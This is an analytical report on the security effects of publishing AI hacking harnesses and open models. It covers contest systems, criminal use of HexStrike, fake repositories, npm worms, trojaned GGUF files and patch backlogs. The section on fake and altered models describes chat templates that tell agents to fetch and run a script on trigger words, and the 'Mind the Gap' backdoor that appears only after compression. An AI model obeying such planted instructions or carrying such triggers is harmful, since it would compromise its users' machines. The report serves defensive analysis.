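DARPA made publishing the systems a condition of its AI Cyber Challenge, reasoning that defenders lacked such tools. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Four teams released their systems the day DARPA announced the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven were available.

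The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stalled two of the strongest systems. Another system ran out of memory on its central machine, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same planted flaw. A published system that keeps running under such conditions saves others a lot of engineering, whatever model they use. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, found 28 vulnerabilities using only non-reasoning models, which are cheaper than the strongest ones, and then rebuilt its system, Buttercup, so that individuals could run it.

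The contest systems were less general than they sound because they depended on small test programs that feed input to a project. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had none. If Snapshelf has none either, its maintainer and an attacker would each have to write one before using such a system.

Some teams have since adapted their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, with prize money from DARPA, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026, including Linux, Android and SQLite. It also reports that operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems, and it mentions use by attackers only as a possibility. The systems also write and test patches, which makes them more useful to maintainers than to criminals.

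### HexStrike AI and its criminal users

HexStrike AI, which has more than 150 specialised agents, connects a model to existing security tools so that it can scan and attack computers over a network. *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that criminals began discussing it within hours of its release in 2025 and said it made exploitation much faster. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some said they had used it on three newly disclosed Citrix flaws and offered others a list of apparently vulnerable machines.

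The published evidence for this was weak. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes screenshots of forum posts by "alleged threat actors". The posts show that criminals were interested, but not that anyone had used HexStrike to break into anything, or that the people posting needed it to do so.

Better evidence came later, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). It describes a suspected Chinese state-linked group using HexStrike and another open framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike chose reconnaissance tools as it went, and Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. Google doesn't report that either attack succeeded, but its account shows that serious attackers use published frameworks. Google also saw attackers experiment with a published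 add-on for Claude Code that supplies notes on over 85,000 past vulnerabilities. Such an add-on spreads expertise directly, because the model can imitate specialists whose work the attacker has never read.

### Novices and experts

One argument for withholding toolchains is that they let novices do what used to take a specialist. The argument for publishing them is that specialists can rebuild them quickly, so withholding would mostly deprive defenders. The case of one Russian-speaking criminal provides some evidence for both. He broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks by exploiting weak passwords, without using any new flaws. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) describes him as having low to medium skill. In December 2025 he was using HexStrike, a published toolchain, and within eight weeks he had replaced it with his own system, which used DeepSeek and Claude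 to plan attacks.

HexStrike may have given the attacker his start, but the AI models that helped him write code soon made it unnecessary. If withholding HexStrike would have delayed him by eight weeks, publishing it added less to the harm than his early use of it suggests. Investigators know about him because he left his tools on a server that anyone could open, as AWS reported. They have no similar record of beginners who tried to build a harness and gave up, so his case can't show how many people publication helps. NopalCyber notes that one address from his campaign later showed signs of a second open framework, CyberStrikeAI, but this suggests only shared infrastructure.

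The team that finished fourth of seven in the contest had an AI write over 90% of its code, another sign that people can easily rebuild a harness. Companies are also publishing new harnesses. A running list by ndurner includes one that Visa released in July 2026, based partly on what the company learned in Project Glasswing. Anthropic can limit who uses Mythos Preview, but the methods participants develop with it can still become public.

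Published harnesses most help people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can run a harness but couldn't build one. AI that writes code is moving many attackers and defenders out of that zone by letting them build their own. Publishing also helps a volunteer maintainer who could build a harness but may never find the time, and that argument for it doesn't weaken as models improve. He could run Provos's workflow on Snapshelf for about $30 with Sonnet, but an attacker could do the same.

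Whether a harness helps attackers or defenders also depends on what it works on. HexStrike works on other people's machines, while DeepSec reads source code, so if a company's code is private, DeepSec helps the company and does little for outsiders. DeepSec is free, but running it on a lot of code can be expensive. *Everything hackable will get hacked*, published by Vercel, puts the cost of each full review of its most important code at tens of thousands of dollars.

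## Counterfeit releases and trojaned rebuilds

A user who downloads a harness or a model runs a stranger's work on his own machine, often with access to his files and passwords. Criminals exploit this by distributing malware under trusted names. Many of the fakes that researchers found in 2026 contained nothing from the original, so making them did not depend on the freedom to copy and alter open code.

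### Lures, rebuilds and hijacks

A criminal who wants to infect Snapshelf users could put up a page for "Snapshelf Pro", copy the real description and offer a download that contains only malware. This kind of lure requires just a program's name and somewhere to post the file, so he could do the same with a closed program or one that doesn't exist.

An attacker could also make a trojaned rebuild, which is much easier with the source code. If the program is closed, he can still package the genuine installer with malware, but hiding malicious code inside the program is harder because he can't rebuild it. Open publication matters even more for models, since nobody can make an altered copy without the weights.

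An attacker could also hijack the maintainer's release channel by stealing the maintainer's password or tampering with the system that builds the program. Users then receive the malware as a normal update from the right publisher. The attacker needs access to the channel, and it makes little difference whether the code is open. The SolarWinds intruders did this to closed software.

Openness also helps counterfeiters because many honest people publish copies of open programs and compressed versions of open models, so an unfamiliar publisher isn't much of a warning sign. But if a company doesn't let anyone else distribute its program, any other account offering it is suspect, and the company can demand the copy's removal on copyright grounds.

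### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a routine update of Claude Code, its coding agent, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The package mistakenly included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace errors in compressed code back to the readable original. Anyone could recover about 512,000 lines of source code from it, according to TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*. Within hours people had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the package, blamed human error and sent copyright notices against the copies. The leak did not include model weights.

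By the next day, criminals had put up GitHub repositories that offered the leaked code as a download. They advertised one as a working version with the business features unlocked and no message limits, and it appeared near the top of Google's results in searches for the leak, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware*. The download installed the infostealer Vidar, which copies saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their own traffic through the victim's computer.

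The leak gave the criminals a topical name to imitate, but they had no use for the 512,000 lines of code. TrendAI linked the same malware to an operation that had been running since February and had imitated more than 25 brands, including GitHub Copilot, the Bloomberg Terminal, a voice changer and a program for 3D printers. It found 38 differently branded archives, all of which delivered the same malware. Some of the imitated programs are open and others closed. Without the leak, the criminals could have carried on imitating the other brands.

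If anything, the secrecy of Claude Code's source was part of the bait. People have no reason to search for a leaked copy of Snapshelf, because its source is free. Similarly, "unlocked" features appeal only to people who would otherwise have to pay for them or do without.

TrendAI searched for similar repositories and found 104 matching related keywords that were created within a week of the leak. It confirmed malware in two of them, but the true share could be higher than 2% because it may have missed some fakes. TrendAI also expects the exposed code to help attackers look for flaws in Claude Code itself, which is a separate risk from fake repositories.

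### Copies that work

In September 2022, Microsoft described a campaign in which open code did matter. A North Korean group that Microsoft called ZINC posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and persuaded people to install altered copies of free programs. These included PuTTY, for logging in to remote computers; Sumatra, for reading PDFs; and TightVNC, for viewing another computer's screen. The altered TightVNC installed its backdoor only after the user chose a particular server from its list, so someone who just opened the program to check it would have seen nothing wrong.

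The recruiters had a reason to supply working programs, because a candidate who couldn't open one might have become suspicious or asked for help. The people behind the Claude Code lure didn't need a working program. An infostealer can take what it wants in a single run, so it hardly matters if the victim then notices that Claude Code wasn't installed. Open code therefore seems to help counterfeiters most when they want to stay unnoticed or have to fool a careful target, which is more typical of spies than of thieves.

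### Hijacked release channels

A developer who maintains an npm package usually installs dozens of other people's packages. Malware in one of those can steal his publishing credentials and use them to infect his own packages, which then infect other developers. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, automates this. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how it steals a publishing token, lists every package the token can reach and publishes infected versions of them. The worm works the same way whether or not a package's source is public.

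On 11 May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used a new variant against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, without first stealing a credential. Anyone can propose a change to TanStack, and the project's automation ran proposed changes automatically. Those runs could write to a cache that the release process also used, and the attackers planted code there. Eight hours later a maintainer accepted a legitimate change, which started a normal release, and the planted code ran as part of it. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026).

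This attack did depend on TanStack being open to outside contributions, but not on anyone reading its libraries' code for flaws. A company that accepts changes only from its own staff would not have had a stranger's code in its build system. But TanStack could have kept accepting outside contributions and run them without access to anything the release process used.

The day after the attack, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. Within days, someone had uploaded a copy to npm as "chalk-tempalte", a misspelling of a genuine package's name. The copy had 825 downloads when The Hacker News' *Four Malicious npm Packages Deliver Infostealers and Phantom Bot DDoS Malware* (2026) reported it. OX Security, which found the copy, said its author had changed almost nothing except the server that received the stolen data. Publishing the worm clearly helped this person. Its contribution to the larger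 campaigns that followed is harder to judge, since their operators may have been able to write such a worm themselves.

One of those campaigns was Miasma, which began on 1 June. Microsoft (2026) identified 32 malicious packages in an npm collection that belongs to Red Hat, the Linux company. The attackers had broken into the system that builds the packages. Tenable, a security company, counts at least 89 packages over three waves. It traces the campaign to a developer's credential that had sat for seven weeks in infostealer logs, the files of stolen data that criminals collect. A lure that needs no open code can therefore lead to the hijack of a genuine open-source project. If Red Hat had known of the theft, it could have cancelled the credential during those seven weeks.

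Another Shai-Hulud variant, ChainDrop, infected more than 1,300 npm packages in August, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The worm also became harder to clean up. The May variant left a program running that wiped the user's home folder if someone cancelled the stolen token, as most victims would do first. It also planted itself in the settings of Claude Code and a popular code editor, so it ran again even after the developer removed the package.

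Researchers sometimes catch a hijacked release quickly. On 8 October attackers released a malicious version of the package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents. Researchers detected it after about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package has around 12,000 downloads a week, which at an even rate is about 13 in 11 minutes. Automated systems could have made many of these downloads.

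A user who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided the Tensorlake release. But waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers may be able to exploit the unpatched flaws within hours. A company could install security fixes at once and delay other updates, though a hijacker could then label a malicious release a security fix.

### Fake and altered models

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified an imitation that had become the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the imitators had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script fetched an infostealer on Windows and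 failed without any visible error on Linux and macOS.

The fake showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the malware reached, but it probably made the fake more visible.

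The imitators did not alter Privacy Filter's weights. They used the model as a lure, and its openness helped them only because people expect to find an open model on Hugging Face. The Claude Code operation also had a GitHub page that used a closed model as a lure, offering Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody can download.

So was a campaign that the company Pluto Security found in the autumn. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports 31 repositories from seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. Together they were downloaded more than 32,000 times. The most popular contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. It ran if the user had enabled an option that lets a model's own Python code run. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts,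 the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, but the campaign presumably cost little to run.

Real trojaned rebuilds of models turned up in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes five repositories with malicious files in GGUF, the usual format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. In two of them, both from one account, the attacker attached a Windows trojan to the end of a working model. Programs that run models never read that part of the file, so the trojan did nothing by itself.

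The attacker activated the trojan through the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges the user's messages before the model reads them. On 26 November he changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack the trojan, though the victim still had to run the command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before that date contain the trojan but not the trigger, so an early user who inspected the model's replies would have found nothing.

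The other three files, from a second account, targeted agents. Their template instructed an agent with command-line access to fetch and run a script whenever the user's message contained words such as "What is". If the agent's harness runs commands without asking, the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into running the script.

All five were "uncensored" or hacking models. People want such models because the original developers trained theirs to refuse. Those developers are unlikely to publish an official version, so users have to trust someone else's. Open weights therefore create a risk for people who download altered copies, and that risk would largely disappear if the weights were closed.

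Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a file identical to one from those repositories was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another popular source of models, and had been downloaded 173 times.

### How rare are malicious models?

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, which makes the rate for that format about one in 45,000.

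The rate is far higher under a broader definition. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in about 51,700. That is about 1.3%, or roughly 8,000 times Düzgün's rate. Many of these files are probably harmless, since a file can count as unsafe just because its format allows code to run when somebody opens it. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many models were built to harm their users.

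Even if Düzgün found every malicious repository, he counted only those online on one day. The five he found were two to five days old when he scanned them. If such repositories typically stay up for a week, five online on any given day would mean about 260 new ones a year. Pluto's attacker alone published 31 in about two months.

A user's risk also depends on what they download. Most of the three million repositories probably attract few users, and the malicious ones are concentrated among models that people search for by names like "uncensored". The five had 2,428 downloads together, but we can't calculate a risk per download without the total for all models. Download counts also include repeat downloads by the same person and downloads by automated systems.

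Scanners mostly detect the threats they were built to recognize. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and the usual model scanners did not flag the November files. The scanners that missed Pluto's fakes checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not analyze what the Python code did. *Models Are Codes* (2024) had already described this weakness in tools that search for particular libraries and function calls. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which two models went unnoticed for more than eight months. Their files were deliberately broken, so the hub's scanner stopped with an error, but a computer reading them would have run the malicious part before reaching the break.

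A scan can also miss malware that isn't in the repository yet. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public website, so the attacker could change what it did without editing the repository. None of these scans would find a model whose training had made it misbehave.

### Behaviour trained into weights

Somebody who adds a backdoor to Snapshelf has to write it in the code. A reviewer might overlook the extra lines, but patch diffing against the genuine version would show exactly where they are. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, each contributing to many behaviours, so no single number encodes the instruction "add a security flaw if the customer is a bank". If an attacker trains this behaviour into a model, comparing it with the original will show that many numbers have changed, but an honest person who retrains a model to write better poetry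 will change many numbers too.

The alternative is to test the model, but a tester who doesn't know what triggers the behaviour is unlikely to find it by chance. Suppose it appears only after a certain sequence of five words, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Researchers with access to the weights can search more efficiently, but a failed search still doesn't prove that the model has no hidden behaviour.

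*Mind the Gap*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference, shows that testing the original weights can also miss malicious behavior that appears only after a model is compressed. Compressing a model mostly means rounding its numbers. If they are rounded to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can choose any value between them without changing the compressed model. The attacker trains a malicious model, then adjusts its numbers within the limits that rounding allows until the uncompressed version behaves well. Anyone who tests that version finds nothing wrong, but users who compress it get the malicious one.

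The researchers tried this on three popular models and nine kinds of GGUF compression. The rate of insecure code was 88.7 percentage points higher in the compressed models than in the uncompressed ones. The difference was 85 points for inserting content of the attacker's choice and about 30 points for refusing harmless requests.

The attacks on Hugging Face users described above all relied on ordinary malware or on readable instructions in the template. Attackers may rarely train malicious behaviour into a model's weights, since a thief who wants passwords has easier ways to get them. But scanners can find only ordinary malware, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

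Templates are much easier to check than weights. Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a template can see the added instructions, and that in January 2026 the more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face had only about 2,600 distinct templates between them. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in under six weeks of full-time work. Attackers can change a template later, as happened in November, but a hub could check each change when somebody makes it.

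### Thousands of fake pages

In late November, researchers at the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages from 175 accounts, along with 1,559 GitHub repositories, that offered cheats for games such as Roblox and steered visitors towards an infostealer. The pages and repositories were lures, which needed neither open code nor open weights. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reports that more than 1,500 of the repositories appeared within 11 hours.

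The speed shows that the attackers had automated the work, but not that they used AI. A simple script can insert game names into a standard page and upload thousands of copies. AI might have helped by varying the pages, which would make them harder to find as a group, but there is no published evidence that it did.

Aikido, another security company, did find such evidence in a smaller campaign of 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, which imitated login screens for Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 29 of the pages showed signs of having been made with DeepSite, Hugging Face's own AI website builder, and that Aikido recovered some of the attackers' prompts. One fake Microsoft login took about 90 minutes of prompting. The AI evidently saved the attackers from writing the page by hand,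 but 90 minutes is slow compared with one page every 26 seconds, so for mass production, copying a finished page matters more than help with making the first one.

### What the defences can check

Each of the usual defences answers a narrow question about a download, and attackers can often arrange for the answer to be reassuring.

| Defence | What it confirms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file came from the holder of a particular key, and nobody has changed it since | A malicious release from someone who has taken over the key or the release process |
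| Build provenance | Which repository and build system produced the package | Malicious code that got into that repository or build system |
| Reproducible build | The package matches its published source | Malicious code in the source itself |
| Model signing | The weights are the ones the developer released | Bad training by the developer, and copies that others have altered or compressed |
| Hub scanning | The file has none of the signs the scanner looks for | New techniques, later changes and trained-in behaviour |

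Signatures work well against someone who swaps a file on its way to the user. They did not stop Miasma or the attack on TanStack, because the genuine release process produced the malicious packages. The packages in both attacks carried valid provenance, a signed record of where they were built. According to the security company StepSecurity, the TanStack attack was the first known case of an npm worm producing packages with valid provenance.

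Another case shows how little an attacker has to change. On 9 September an attacker used the account of a small package's maintainer for 105 minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, the attacker altered three lines so that any change to the main code would start a release, and later made the process run without human approval. The malicious version was the latest one for about 36 minutes and had a valid provenance record that pointed to the attacker's own change. CloudSEK, which investigated, wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The record later helped investigators find the change they needed to examine.

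Provenance also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. Until this autumn, npm identified a package's GitHub repository by name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package, with a valid provenance record naming the stranger's repository. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. Bloom told GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

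Reproducible builds would have done better against the TanStack attack, where the malicious file was in the packages but not in the project's own source. Someone who rebuilt a package on a clean machine would have got a different result from the published package, provided the package could be rebuilt exactly. Only open code has this protection, since outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source. But somebody has to compare the two versions before users install the package, and the comparison would not have helped in the September case, where the attacker changed the source. A reader could have spotted that malware in the public code, though it was one line in a 99-kilobyte file.

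Repeating a model's compression and comparing the files, as Liu and Tsai did, would expose a trojan at the end of a file or an altered template. It would not expose the attack in *Mind the Gap*, where the attacker also supplies the uncompressed model, and compressing it correctly produces the malicious copy. The user is safe only if the comparison starts from weights that a trustworthy developer has signed.

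Scanning at the registry is the most convenient defence because it protects people who check nothing themselves, but it can miss known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that npm's scan let through four releases in September that contained a Shai-Hulud payload researchers had already documented.

None of these defences helps a user who trusts the wrong publisher. The imitators of Privacy Filter could have signed their files, published an accurate build record and let anyone reproduce the result, and every check would have passed, even though OpenAI had nothing to do with the repository. Their page linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but anyone can add such a link. A link from OpenAI's own site to the repository would have been good evidence, and a user can check for one in a few seconds.

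People do less of this checking because they leave more of the installation to AI agents. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without reviewing the package or its maintainer. If one installation in 100,000 brought in malware, a developer's computer would have about a 4% chance of infection in a year, and a company with 100 such computers would almost certainly have at least one infected.

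## Whether defenders can turn findings into fixes

Checking that a download is genuine doesn't protect a user from flaws in the program itself. Models and harnesses now find such flaws cheaply, but somebody still has to fix them.

### The steps after a finding

Suppose a security company runs a harness on Snapshelf and sends the maintainer a report. He first checks whether the flaw is real, which used to take a lot of work. When the CyberGym researchers let agents search freely, the agents found 759 crashes in 60 projects, as noze recounts in *GLM-5.3*. The researchers sorted the crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days, about one for every 84 crashes.

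Reports have improved since then. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps thirty billion installations. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI-assisted reports often include a good proof of concept, which was once hard for reporters to produce and now takes "a prompt or two".

Next, the maintainer decides how serious the flaw is. Models are less reliable at this. Anthropic had security firms check 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. If the maintainer works on Snapshelf one evening a week, a wrong rating can lead him to spend that evening on the less dangerous of two flaws.

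The maintainer then has to write the fix. Some patches that come with AI reports are almost right, but Stenberg says that more often a person has to read a very long report and work out the repair. One report to curl had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainer also has to find out which old versions have the flaw, write an advisory and make a release. Publishing the fix creates more work, because people immediately run their models on it to look for similar mistakes nearby.

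Finally, users have to install the update, and the patch gap lasts until they do. A new version of curl may take years to reach a printer, if it ever does.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. If reviewers kept confirming these ratings at the same rate, about 3,900 would be confirmed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the work's progress as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) reports its progress as of 2 November.

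| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The May figure for confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers unchecked, sometimes at their request, so maintainers can receive more reports than reviewers confirmed and forwarded.

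Maintainers seem to have started with the worst flaws. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical, and 22 (2%) of the other 1,066.

The patch rate can be low soon after a wave of reports because maintainers have had little time to fix the flaws. Suppose Anthropic reported 100 flaws a week and maintainers fixed every one exactly six weeks later. They would have fixed 25% after eight weeks (200 of 800) and 77% after 26 weeks (2,000 of 2,600), without working any faster. Anthropic gave the short time as one reason for the May figures, since it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. It also said that it probably missed patches released without an advisory, and that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

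By November, the first explanation mostly no longer applied. Maintainers had had more than five months, well over 90 days, to deal with all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, maintainers had patched only 39% of the group. The share dealt with is probably somewhat higher, because some reports were false alarms, maintainers decided not to fix some flaws, and Anthropic may still not know about some patches.

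Reports are also arriving much faster than patches. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, clearing that backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Anthropic's statement that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average makes patching sound quicker than it is. That average can include only flaws already patched, and in May the slow ones were still unpatched.

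Findings also pile up before they reach maintainers. In November, Anthropic had about 28,000 possible flaws that were still unreviewed and unreported. Reviewers had confirmed another 4,147 that were also unreported, though some were duplicates of known flaws. Anthropic calls human review the bottleneck, and the review is worth having, since 94% of the findings checked so far were real. But hiring more reviewers would move much of the backlog to maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

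Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic does publish a hash, a short code calculated from the details, for each finding it reports or plans to report. Outsiders can use the hash to confirm later that nobody has changed those details, but they can't judge whether a flaw is serious until the details are public. By November, the public list included flaws in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the FreeBSD operating system.

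### Z.ai's ledger

Z.ai published a similar list when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The list covers 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the model's release as good for defenders.

By 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, by noze's count. It rated 1,097 of the 2,436 as high or critical. Outside teams had submitted most of the 2,436: Clouditera Security sent 1,364, and two university laboratories and the company nsfocus sent another 742. The ledger is therefore better evidence of a large Chinese effort to find flaws than of what GLM-5.3 can do alone. The count of 53 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 97, because a flaw can be public without a patch, or patched while its details stay secret.

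Both companies reported flaws in the Linux kernel, but outsiders can't tell how many of the same flaws they found while the details stay secret. A large overlap would mean that some maintainers were sorting two reports of the same flaw. It would also mean that attackers with a similar model would probably find the shared flaws too, which is a reason to fix those first.

### Projects with paid staff

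Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is nearly three times as many as the maintainers of all 281 projects Anthropic had contacted were known to have patched by 22 May. It is also more than ten times as many as Mozilla found with Claude Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148.

Mozilla and the open-source volunteers had access to findings from the same model, so the difference is mostly in what happened next. Mozilla employs people who know the code, has automated tests that show whether a fix breaks something, and decides when to release. When a stranger sends a report to a volunteer, it has to wait until the volunteer reads it.

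Companies working on their own code show the same advantage. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic doesn't give the vulnerabilities' severity, so many may have been minor or easy to fix.

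### curl's year

curl is in a better position than most volunteer projects, because Stenberg has worked on it full-time since 2019 and some customers pay for support. Even so, its team has spent 2026 changing its rules to cope with reports.

From April 2019, curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, using money from the Internet Bug Bounty fund. In *The pressure*, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities in the early years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted convincing chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports.

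Invented reports to curl had practically disappeared by spring, but the number of reports grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March, when the project returned to the reporting site HackerOne without rewards. It's hard to know how much ending the rewards helped, since models were also improving quickly in those months. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were detailed and accurate.

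False reports had been annoying, but the team could close them, while a correct report needs someone who can repair the code. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on reports, and his wife told him she was worried about his hours. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to publish, a record for the project.

Other maintainers describe a similar trend. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports that more than twenty open-source projects confirmed the trend in his informal poll, and says that very few reporters help write a fix. In the April mailing-list discussion about embargoes, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, said their processes were "bursting at the seams".

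Most problems reported to curl are minor. In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all, and the remaining report had the problem backwards.

Suppose Snapshelf's maintainer received the same 45 reports and spent an hour assessing each one, then two hours repairing each of the 41 real problems. That would take 127 hours, or about 16 weeks at eight hours a week. If he repaired only the five vulnerabilities, he would still need 55 hours, because he would have to assess all 45 reports to find them. Better patches from the AI would save him at most 10 of those 55 hours, whereas more accurate severity ratings could save most of the other 45.

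The same Anthropic service also found curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, which could let a malicious server take over a program that uploads data to it. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that his team confirmed the flaw within hours of the report on 15 September and released the fix two weeks earlier than planned. An attack would have required many conditions to be met at once, and Stenberg thinks a crash was the most likely result. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in its first scan of curl, in the spring. Unless the September flaw entered the code later, that scan missed it, so a project can't assume that one scan by a strong model has found all its serious flaws.

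Since 26 October, the curl team has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, and describes the change as part of a survival strategy. It lets a small team share its work, but puts its users at somewhat more risk.

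### What the money pays for

Much of the help that reached open-source projects in 2026 went towards finding and sorting flaws. Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process and sort bug reports. Anthropic also scans projects at its own expense, has hired six firms to check the results, and offers maintainers help through a programme called Claude for Open Source. Maintainers do need help with sorting, as the 45 reports to curl showed, but somebody still has to write and release the fixes.

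Stenberg would rather the companies that build products on curl paid for support contracts, so that the project could employ more developers. He doesn't expect many of them to. curl has no parent company or foundation, which gives the team freedom but leaves it without an organisation to raise money.

The Internet Bug Bounty has paused its payments, and Stenberg thinks the flood of reports contributed. The fund rewarded people for finding flaws when that skill was scarce. Rewarding fixes would now make more sense, though careless fixes from strangers could also give maintainers more to check.

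### Early access under Project Glasswing

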